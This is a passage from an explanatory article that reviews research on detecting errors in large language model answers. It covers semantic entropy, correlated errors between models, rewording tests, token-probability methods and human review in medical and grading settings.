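*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

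More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about two percentage points. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation, a measure of how much the models' accuracy varies, raised it by more than five points. A team that buys its second model from another company may therefore get less independence than it expects.

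These results are compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because the leaderboard figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. If a second model is wrong on a fifth of the first model's errors and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the overlap is 12%. Multiple-choice questions also make matches more likely, because they offer only a few wrong options.

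Some evidence suggests that models from different companies share repeated errors in particular. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% predicted by their general preferences for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, which wasn't statistically significant. On the questions that both companies' models got wrong, an average of about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of Claude's agreed on one answer. The test was small, and a few of the supposed errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

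Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two things that determine how often a pair of models accepts the same false claim. One is how often each model accepts false claims, p₁ and p₂. The other is the correlation between their errors, ρ:

Shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average for models from the same family in one set of tests, both would accept 9.8%. With a correlation of 0.26, the average for models from different families, this falls to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10% of false claims, it falls to 6.3%. Choosing a more accurate second model can therefore help more than choosing one from a different family.

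In those tests, pairs from the same family shared errors about as often as pairs from different families, on 9.8% and 8.9% of false claims. With another way of reading the models' hidden states, the rate was slightly lower for same-family pairs, at 8.4% compared with 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team should measure the pair it plans to use. The rates would probably be lower for open questions, because the 15 models in this study judged claims as true or false, which leaves only one way to be wrong.

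Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that finds some shared errors without an answer key. The test gives each model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error on whichever is false. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers. The test can't find an error if the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

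Adding many more models doesn't completely remove the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that some open-ended math and coding problems were answered wrongly by all 67 models it compared. Multiple-choice tests had almost no such questions, perhaps because at least one of 67 models is likely to pick the right option by luck. When every model is wrong, voting can't produce the right answer, but comparing the models can still flag the question if their wrong answers differ.

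*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as possible causes. But forecasting is a weak test of shared misconceptions, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster makes a large error in the same direction.

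### Errors that survive resampling but not rewording

Rewording a question can expose a mistake that more samples only repeat, as in the earlier example of Albany, Georgia. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses rewording to classify errors. Its team, which includes Yarin Gal, also an author of the *Nature* study, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. For each question a model got wrong, they tried up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five randomness settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a "semantic illusion". If none did but the model said at least once that it was unsure, they classed it as expressed uncertainty. If the model was wrong every time and never said it was unsure, they called the error a "confabulation".

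In the 2024 *Nature* paper, "confabulation" meant an arbitrary error. The 2026 paper instead uses the word for an error that persists through every version the researchers tried. They base this on the clinical meaning, a false account that fills a gap in a patient's memory. Other researchers, including Li and Du in another 2026 paper, still use the 2024 meaning.

The wrong answers in the new category can differ from each other, so it isn't the same as a repeated error. The next table shows how the terms overlap, assuming no answer expresses uncertainty.

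| Behavior on the original question | Some rewording or other setting gives the right answer | Nothing tried gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer varies between samples | 2024: confabulation. 2026: semantic illusion. | 2024 and 2026: confabulation. |
| Same wrong answer in every sample | Repeated error. 2026: semantic illusion. | Repeated error. 2026: confabulation. |

The model that alternates between G12C and G12D belongs in the top left if its graded answer is wrong, because some of its samples are right. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays would belong in the top right if no version of the question produced the right date. Semantic entropy can flag both. It misses the errors in the bottom row, but rewording the question can help with those on the left.

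With ten rewordings per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations in the new sense and 2% were expressed uncertainty. The researchers then instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The instruction is easy to try, but the result doesn't mean the model would reliably admit its ignorance, because a single expression of uncertainty in any version of a question was enough to move an error out of the confabulation group.

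Even when a model could produce the right answer, it usually did so rarely. For half of Gemma's semantic illusions, the model answered correctly on at most 17% of the 30 rewordings, and for half of Llama's, on at most 13%. If each rewording had an independent 17% chance of success, five would produce at least one right answer 61% of the time, and ten would do so 84% of the time. A majority vote over those ten answers would usually still be wrong. The team should therefore treat any disagreement between the answers to different wordings as a reason for review, and let a person choose the answer.

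The labels depend on what the researchers tried, because another rewording might recover the right answer and change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion. It can't change the label the other way. The labels were fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Because Kim, Gal and colleagues also varied the sampling randomness, some semantic illusions may be ordinary arbitrary errors that a second sample would have corrected. Their results therefore don't show what share of repeated errors rewording alone would correct.

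They applied these labels to 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting errors, including SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy. The table shows the average share of errors missed by the seven detectors that use some measure of uncertainty.

| Labels based on | Confabulations missed | Semantic illusions missed | Expressed uncertainty missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
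| Also an invitation to say "I don't know" | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors were best at finding cases where the model would admit it was unsure, which are the easiest for users to notice. They missed half of the errors that the model kept asserting even when invited to say it didn't know. That 50% is only a rough guide because the group was small and the detectors' results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. Among the detectors that use uncertainty, those that read hidden states did best on confabulations, and those that rely on the model's stated confidence did worst. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that hidden-state probes were the best existing way to detect repeated errors.

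### Checking against outside sources

Rewording the question can't recover a fact that the model never learned, and other models may lack it too, but a document can supply it. The software can search for a relevant passage and use an entailment model, like the one that groups the samples, to test whether the passage supports or contradicts the answer. If every sample gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, a passage that gives 1937 will still contradict the answer.

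In tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues, methods that brought in external knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged. Methods that worked only during or after the model's answer, without outside information, corrected almost none. Even the higher rate is low, and the researchers suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the fact the model is missing. Flagging an answer for review is easier than correcting it, because the software can send a person both the answer and a passage that casts doubt on it without working out which is right.

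Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system could use semantic entropy to decide when a model needs search or retrieval. This saves money but misses repeated errors, because their low entropy doesn't trigger a search. To catch them, a service has to look up some answers that passed the check, such as every drug dose or legal deadline.

Sources are less useful for catching faulty reasoning. A document is unlikely to contain the solution to a customer's particular calculation, so the service should do the calculation in ordinary software. Sources can also contain the same mistake as the model's answer. If the model learned a false date from a widely copied web page, a search may return one of the copies. Reviewers should compare the answer with a record made around the time of the event, such as a newspaper report of the bridge's opening, before they treat a matching source as confirmation.

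## Does the check still work on newer models?

In several comparisons from 2026, semantic entropy was much worse at detecting errors than in the 2024 *Nature* study. In one test of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, on four of seven datasets. These comparisons also changed the tasks and the way the software grouped answers, so they don't prove that newer models caused the decline. None of them included models released in late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

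### A bank's test of GPT-5.4

Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) on seven datasets. Four have about 200 questions each: AmbigQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD with its passages, and finance and law questions from Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall. For the other three, the models summarized 171 invented financial texts full of similar names and figures, read the amounts on 154 handwritten cheques, and answered 30 sets of five questions about long documents. The fifth question in each set has no answer in the document, so any answer to it is made up.

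The researchers drew 10 samples per question, or 20 for the cheques, at temperature 1. They turned each sample into an embedding and grouped samples whose similarity passed a cut-off, set between 0.80 and 0.95 for each dataset. The table shows the AUROC for GPT-5.4. "Graded similarity" is the von Neumann entropy of the same embeddings. CoCoA also uses the token probabilities of the delivered answer, while TopK and Stacked use the token probabilities of all the samples.

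| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
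| Cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.481 and 0.624 on the six text datasets and 0.500 on the cheques. Correcting for meanings missing from the samples, as McCabe and colleagues proposed, changed these scores by at most 0.025.

Pawar and colleagues attribute the low scores to wrong answers whose samples all agree. The share of wrong answers whose samples all fell into one cluster ranged from 39% on AmbigQA to 99% on the financial summaries. These errors can at best tie with right answers, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.805 on AmbigQA or 0.505 on the financial summaries.

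Model age doesn't explain the result. On the four text datasets with about 200 questions, semantic entropy averaged 0.52 for the older GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, 0.59 for GPT-5.1 and 0.56 for GPT-5.4. The tasks may matter more. Unlike the models in the *Nature* study, these models could read the SQuAD passages, and a model that misreads a passage may misread it the same way every time.

### Did the samples really agree?

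If all the samples fall into one cluster, either the model repeated an error or the software merged answers that differed. Embeddings make wrong merges likely on these tasks. For example, the right answer to one finance question is 15 December 2022, and a model answered 15 December 2021. Two samples that differed only in the year would have very similar embeddings, as would two summaries that disagreed on a single figure.

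The graded scores for GPT-5.4, which use the same embeddings without a cut-off, support this explanation. They reached 0.750 on the financial summaries and 0.774 on the cheques, so the samples must have varied in ways that helped to predict errors, and the clustering discarded that information. But the pattern didn't hold for GPT-4.1-mini or Llama 3.3 70B, whose graded scores on the financial summaries were 0.468 and 0.306. A stricter cut-off didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers tried values up to 0.98 with GPT-4.1-mini, the best entropy score on the summaries was 0.508.

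The study didn't test an entailment model, so it doesn't show how the *Nature* version would have done. That version would probably have failed on the summaries in the opposite way, by putting nearly every one in its own cluster, as happens with resampled biographies.

The datasets are too small to identify the best alternative. In the GPT-4.1-mini results, the leading method's 95% confidence interval overlaps at least one competitor's on every dataset. On the long documents, with 30 examples, TopK's interval runs from 0.50 to 0.90. But the results do show that standard semantic entropy did worse than the best alternative on some tasks. On the finance questions, semantic entropy's interval is 0.42 to 0.59, while TopK's is 0.66 to 0.81. The best method's interval is also entirely above semantic entropy's on HotpotQA, SQuAD and the cheques.

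### Adding token probabilities

Token probabilities can reveal doubt that ten samples miss. Suppose a model reading a cheque gives the digit 3 a probability of 90% and the digit 8 a probability of 10%. There is a 35% chance that all ten samples will say 3, which would make the semantic entropy zero. The entropy of the probabilities at that digit would still be 0.33. TopK averages this token entropy over all the samples and adds a term for how much the model's confidence varies between them:

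TopK = average token entropy + variance of the samples' average log-probabilities

The software calculates token entropy from the most likely candidates for each token, using up to five if the model's provider returns them. For GPT-5.4 it received only one, so the entropy term was always zero and TopK depended entirely on the variance. With GPT-4.1-mini, using three candidates instead of one raised the AUROC on the finance questions from 0.621 to 0.721.

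Among questions whose samples formed one cluster, wrong answers had a higher median TopK score than right answers on six of the seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers scored below the median for right answers. If a model repeats an error and gives the error's tokens high probabilities, neither measure will detect it.

Pawar and colleagues also trained two combinations on graded answers. Gated uses semantic entropy if the samples form several clusters, and otherwise uses a classifier based on token probabilities. A possible weakness is that it mixes two scales, so a question with an entropy of 0.5 ranks as less risky than one whose samples all agree but whose answer the classifier gives a 60% chance of being wrong. Stacked avoids this by using a single classifier trained on both kinds of evidence. Across 26 combinations of model and dataset, Stacked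 had or shared the highest AUROC in 11, CoCoA in seven, TopK in five, Gated in three and the purely semantic scores in one.

The researchers also measured how many errors each method caught at false-positive rates from 1% to 15%. At 1% to 3%, TopK did best on AmbigQA and HotpotQA, Stacked on the finance questions and SQuAD, and Gated on the cheques. At higher rates, CoCoA did best on AmbigQA. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% caught substantially more errors on the finance questions, SQuAD and the cheques, but few more on the financial summaries or long documents. Standard semantic entropy can't flag unanimous answers, so it could catch at most 61% of the errors on AmbigQA and 1% on the financial summaries.

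The alternatives can be unstable. When the researchers generated a new set of answers with GPT-4.1-mini, TopK's AUROC on the financial summaries fell from 0.610 to 0.309, which is worse than chance. A team that had adopted TopK after the first run would then have tended to review good summaries before bad ones.

### Benchmarks of smaller models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. Its main tests used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and drew five samples per question at temperature 1. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models. The SelfCheckGPT column is for the version that uses an entailment model, and the token-probability column uses only the delivered answer.

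| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Token probabilities | Trained hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Math | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Science | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

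SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples as semantic entropy and did better on five of the seven tasks, so the samples contained useful information that the entropy did not capture. Unlike semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the delivered answer. Semantic entropy did better on science and code, where it roughly matched the token probabilities of a single answer. The hidden-state classifier had an advantage because it learned from graded answers in each dataset.

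The low math score probably comes from the set-up. The models wrote out their reasoning, and two correct solutions can reach the same number by different steps. If the software clusters whole solutions, it may count these as different answers. Pishehvar and colleagues extracted the final answers first, and their AUROC on grade-school math problems was 0.865 with five samples.

Some of the figures also look odd. The main results include more than 500 AUROCs, and none is below 0.5, although dozens are just above it. Weak methods normally score on both sides of 0.5, so Li and colleagues may have reversed the scores of methods that fell below it. For Qwen3-8B, two different token-probability methods have identical results on four of the eight tasks, which suggests a copying error. The large gaps in the table are therefore more informative than the small ones.

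*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 150 questions each. Semantic entropy from five samples tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so Cherif reports reversing the scores before comparing methods. A review team couldn't do this without graded answers. Asking the model to rate its own answer gave an AUROC of 0.688, and a simpler measure of agreement between samples gave 0.638.

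Cherif suggests that small models settle on common misconceptions when they are wrong and phrase right answers in varied ways. But the original direction worked for some models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of the four, the reversed score had an AUROC of 0.307 on TruthfulQA, so the original score would have had an AUROC of 0.693. Combining datasets may also have contributed to the reversal. About 93% of the TruthfulQA answers were wrong, compared with 2.5% of the answers to a set of school science questions. The combined score therefore compares many wrong answers from one dataset with right answers from another. The result is affected by any difference in how answers vary between the two datasets.

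### Performance in other languages

A model makes more errors in languages where it has learned less, but the check may still detect them. In January 2026, Datta and colleagues published a test of four Mistral and Llama models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. On questions about capitals, average accuracy was 77% in English, 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. Semantic entropy's average AUROC differed from its English level by 0.10 in Bengali and 0.12 in Urdu.

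The researchers conclude that detection suffers much less than accuracy, because the accuracy gap is more than four times the detection gap in both languages. This comparison makes the check look more robust than it is, since a score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. If the check scored 0.75 in English, a drop of 0.12 would remove almost half of its advantage over chance.

Classifiers that read the model's hidden states or attention patterns did better than semantic entropy in every language, but they were trained on graded answers in that language. When the researchers trained the attention-based classifier only on English, its average AUROC on capitals was 22% lower in German than in English and 35% lower in Urdu. Semantic entropy doesn't need graded answers, which helps a team that has none in its users' language.

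Results can vary between models. On the multilingual reading questions in *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B.

### Does later training make the samples less varied?

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many then train it to prefer the better of two answers, often with direct preference optimization (DPO). This later training can make a model's answers more alike. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yang and Holtzman that this training reduces the number of plausible next steps from about 12 to 1.2. Over ten steps, that would be a drop from about 62 billion plausible continuations to about six.

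Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often all the samples for a TruthfulQA question fell into one cluster. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 1.0% before post-training and 28.5% after it. For a Mistral-based model, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and to 4.0% after DPO. But it was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, a Llama-based model that also went through DPO, so the effect depends on how developers train the model.

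These rates include correct answers, for which agreement is harmless. They also depend on the clustering method. Liu mainly grouped answers by shared word pairs, so rambling answers from a model before its later training would fall into many clusters even if they repeated the same fact. In a larger test of 790 questions, the answers formed a single cluster for 40% of questions when grouped by word pairs and 79% when grouped by embeddings. TruthfulQA is also an especially hard test for these checks because its questions target common misconceptions.

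Raising the temperature helps only a little. In Liu's tests, the one-cluster rate was 62% at a temperature of 0.3 and still 38% at 1.5. In the BNY study, a higher temperature reduced the rate on HotpotQA from 89% to 79%, and Stacked detected errors better. But on AmbigQA, Stacked's AUROC fell from 0.700 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.461 at 1.2.

Another option is to train the model to vary its answers. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (July 2026), Li, Dai and Li found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on SQuAD came with ten identical samples. They fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on several paraphrases of each right answer, and used DPO to make the models prefer a varied set of paraphrases to a repetitive one. The table averages the results over three models and three datasets.

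| Training | Semantic entropy's AUROC | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.712 | 40.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 35.5% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases | 0.749 | 38.6% |
| DPO for variety | 0.746 | 41.0% |
| Paraphrases, then DPO | 0.761 | 38.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the largest gain, so variety wasn't the only cause. Using DPO to increase variety looks like the best compromise because it improved detection without lowering average accuracy. DPO made answers less varied in Liu's experiment and more varied in this one, so the effect depends on which answers the training rewards.

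Li and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on paraphrases, entropy rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. A likely reason is that a model that knows a fact can reword it without changing it, while a model that is guessing may change the fact along with the wording. At a false-positive rate of 20%, semantic entropy missed 33.7% of the errors on NQ-Open before fine-tuning and 19.0% after it. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. The researchers also report that samples from a fine-tuned model can reveal errors in the original model's answers. A team with access to the model's weights could therefore keep the original for its users and draw the samples from a fine-tuned copy.

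Later training doesn't always defeat the check. The six models in the *Nature* study's short-answer tests were all trained to follow instructions or chat. Li and colleagues also started from models trained this way, and semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.73 to 0.78 before they changed the models. That is close to the *Nature* study's 2024 average. The tasks were similar, with short answers clustered by an entailment model.

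### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they give an answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of them, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on 17 tasks. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers could compare final answers directly. They measured the majority share instead of semantic entropy. They also asked the model to state its confidence with each answer, and averaged that figure over the samples that gave the majority answer. A combined score gives the two equal weight:

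Combined score = 0.5 × majority share + 0.5 × average stated confidence

The table shows the average AUROC.

| Subject | Majority share, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

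Agreement between samples still predicted errors in these models, but stated confidence predicted them slightly better with the same number of samples. A score combining the two measures did better with two samples than either measure alone with eight. This saves a lot of computing because each sample is long.

Combining majority share with stated confidence helps partly because stated confidence can distinguish between unanimous answers. If all eight samples choose B, the majority share is 1 regardless of stated confidence. The combined score is 0.975 if the average stated confidence is 95%, and 0.80 if it is 60%. A reviewer would see the less confident answer first, even though the samples agreed on both questions. An error that the model repeats with high confidence would still pass the check.

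Del and colleagues also compared long and short reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, using the same total number of tokens. Agreement was a much weaker signal with long reasoning, while stated confidence remained a strong one. They suggest that a model may consider and reject alternatives within one long chain of reasoning. Some doubt that would otherwise produce different answers may then appear only in the reasoning, which a check on final answers doesn't cover.

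## How well does it choose which answers people should review?

In a simulation with medical images, discrete semantic entropy flagged just over half of GPT-4o's answers, including about 77% of its errors. With the same threshold, it flagged about half of GPT-4.1's errors. Both results are better than random selection, but 24% of GPT-4o's unflagged answers and 32% of GPT-4.1's were still wrong. The simulation involved no reviewers, and experiments with people suggest that warnings make them more cautious but often no more accurate.

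### Which errors did the filter catch in radiology?

Wienholt and colleagues put 706 questions about medical images to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public test divided equally among questions about the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ and any abnormality. The other 206 were about images from routine hospital examinations, each with a confirmed diagnosis.

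As in the *Nature* study, the researchers graded one low-temperature answer to each question and computed the entropy from separate samples, in this case 15. A medical student did the grading, and two senior radiologists decided the doubtful cases. The researchers then removed every question with an entropy above a cutoff of either 0.6 or 0.3 (base 10) and recalculated accuracy on the rest.

At the 0.3 threshold, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 whose answers the filter accepted. These percentages mean that GPT-4o got 341 of the 706 questions wrong, and that 79 of those errors were among the accepted answers. The 372 answers flagged for review contained the other 262 errors, compared with about 180 expected in a random sample of the same size.

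The paper reports 63.8% accuracy for GPT-4.1 on the 499 accepted answers, which appears to be a misprint. The same table lists accuracies of 76.1% on 373 VQA-Med answers and 45.2% on 126 answers about the hospital images. That makes 341 correct answers out of 499, or 68.3%, which also matches the stated gain of 13.5 points over the original 54.8%. For GPT-4o at the 0.6 threshold, the paper reports 62.9%, but the separate results and the stated gain both imply 65.9%. The next table uses the corrected figures.

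| Model and threshold | Answers flagged | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | Errors accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 0.6 | 207 | 171 of 341 | 36 | 170 | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o, 0.3 | 372 | 262 of 341 | 110 | 79 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.6 | 80 | 71 of 319 | 9 | 248 | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, 0.3 | 207 | 161 of 319 | 46 | 158 | 68.3% |

At 0.3, half of GPT-4.1's errors passed the filter. If the printed 63.8% were correct, the filter would have caught only 43% of the errors.

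GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but its samples agreed more often, so fewer of its answers exceeded the 0.3 threshold for review. A team that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without changing the threshold would have had 44% fewer answers to review, but twice as many errors would have reached users. If reviewers corrected every flagged error, 89% of GPT-4o's final answers would be right, compared with 78% of GPT-4.1's.

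Some accepted errors showed no disagreement, such as GPT-4o's wrong answer "Noncontrast MRI", which had an entropy of zero. An answer could also pass with considerable disagreement, as in the earlier example of a nine-to-six split between two diagnoses. The filter would flag an 11, 3, 1 split, which scores 0.317, even though its leading answer has more support. The looser 0.6 threshold would pass a question even if its 15 samples split 4, 4, 4, 3 among four diagnoses, which scores 0.599.

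The filter did worst on the hospital images. It accepted 29 of GPT-4o's 206 answers, and 15 of those were wrong. Wienholt and colleagues describe their results as a best case, because people had already selected the most informative slice from each three-dimensional scan. They also say a radiologist should verify the answers before anyone acts on them in safety-critical uses.

### Would a simpler rule have done as well?

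Both models were much worse at identifying abnormalities than at the other VQA-Med tasks. GPT-4.1 got 16 of the 125 abnormality questions right (12.8%). At the 0.3 threshold, the filter accepted 31 of these answers, of which three were right (9.7%), and flagged the other 94, of which 13 were right (13.8%). That difference could easily be chance, but these results give no reason to trust GPT-4.1's low-entropy answers about abnormalities.

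This suggests a rule of sending every abnormality question to a person, which needs no sampling. The table compares this rule with the entropy filter on the 500 VQA-Med questions.

| Model | What goes to a person | Number of reviews | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Entropy above 0.6 | 108 | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | All abnormality questions | 125 | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | Entropy above 0.3 | 195 | 79.0% |
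| GPT-4.1 | Entropy above 0.3 | 127 | 76.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | All abnormality questions | 125 | 80.0% |

For GPT-4.1, the simple rule leaves a more accurate set of answers than the entropy filter with almost the same number of reviews. For GPT-4o, the two look about equally good after allowing for the different numbers of reviews. The comparison somewhat favours the simple rule, because the rule relies on knowing which category turned out to be hard. However, a small pilot would have identified that category, because both models failed on more than 85% of the abnormality questions.

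Entropy still adds some information within the easier categories. Among GPT-4.1's 375 answers about scan type, plane and organ, the filter flagged 33, of which 14 (42%) were wrong. That is about twice the 20% error rate for all 375, but the filter missed the other 61 errors. A team could send all abnormality questions to a person and use entropy to choose among the rest, though it would probably miss most of the errors there.

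### Using agreement between two models

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) describes a similar simulation, which tested whether agreement between two models can be used to decide which patient messages need human attention. Models sorted 300 messages into four levels: self-care, a routine appointment, clinician review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. If two models chose the same level, the system accepted it; otherwise, a person would decide.

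Zhou and Li tried five pairs of models, which disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of the messages. When both models chose the same level, it was right only 54% to 60% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B disagreed on 108 messages and agreed on 192, but they were wrong on about 77 of those 192.

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on about 172 messages and were wrong on about 75 of them. At least about 59 of these shared mistakes must have been too cautious, because GPT-4o-mini chose too low a level for only about 16 of the 300 messages. Overcautious answers would waste clinicians' time, but they are less dangerous than telling someone with a serious illness to stay at home.

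Zhou and Li also found that the models' agreement was highly reliable on self-care but right only about a quarter of the time on the 24-to-48-hour level. They suggest that a future system might accept agreed self-care labels "under audit", but that people should review all urgent and emergency cases even if the models agree.

The simulation assumes that people always make the right decision on the messages they receive, which is optimistic because those messages are likely to be the ambiguous ones. The reference labels also came from two researchers rather than clinicians.

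### Does entropy predict where people disagree?

Some answers need review because the right judgement is debatable. Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, tested whether semantic entropy can identify such cases in schoolwork. For each of 2,750 short student answers, GPT-4 wrote six explanations of how it would grade the answer, each up to 30 words long. The researchers clustered the explanations by meaning and compared their entropy with the difference between two human graders' scores.

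The correlation between entropy and how much the graders disagreed was weak, at 0.17, so entropy accounted for about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The AUROC for identifying answers with large disagreements was 0.598. The correlation was about 0.2 in biology and English, and close to zero in science and English language arts.

One reason may be that explanations can differ even when they support the same grade. In a task comparing koalas and pandas with pythons, one explanation was that the student hadn't mentioned pythons, and another was that the student had described diets without contrasting them. The entropy was 1.33, although the two graders gave the same score. In a science task, the explanations were identical and the entropy was zero, but the graders disagreed.

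Iyer and colleagues argue that even a weak signal can help sort a queue. Their test doesn't show whether entropy would find GPT-4's grading mistakes. A school would need to know that before letting GPT-4 grade the unflagged answers, since GPT-4's average score exactly matched the first human grader's for only 52% of the answers. Clustering the sampled grades instead of the explanations would be a more direct test.

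### What do people do when they see conflicting answers?

No reviewer saw the flagged answers in any of these simulations. *Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health using semantic entropy*, by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, describes the measure's usefulness in clinical applications as untested. Jannik Kossen and Yarin Gal worked on both this paper and the *Nature* study. The closest evidence comes from experiments that showed members of the public contradictory or uncertain answers.

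In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half.

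Participants agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers that had a consistent explanation and 69.7% of those with a contradictory one, so the contradictions helped, but participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. The effect is uncertain because the contradictions occurred in only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. The contradictions were also within a single answer, so a conflict between separate samples might have a different effect.

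Links to sources helped too. When wrong answers came without an explanation, participants agreed with 78.2% of those that had no links and 68.2% of those that had them. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When people did click, they gave the right answer to 37.0% of the questions that Theta had got wrong, compared with 24.2% when they didn't. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't.

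Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, tested conflicts between whole answers. They gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the United Kingdom, the correct answer, and others gave Germany. People who saw conflicting passages had a lower opinion of the AI system and understood the text better. Both effects were larger with two passages than with three, so a reviewer may do better with one example of each conflicting answer than with every sample.

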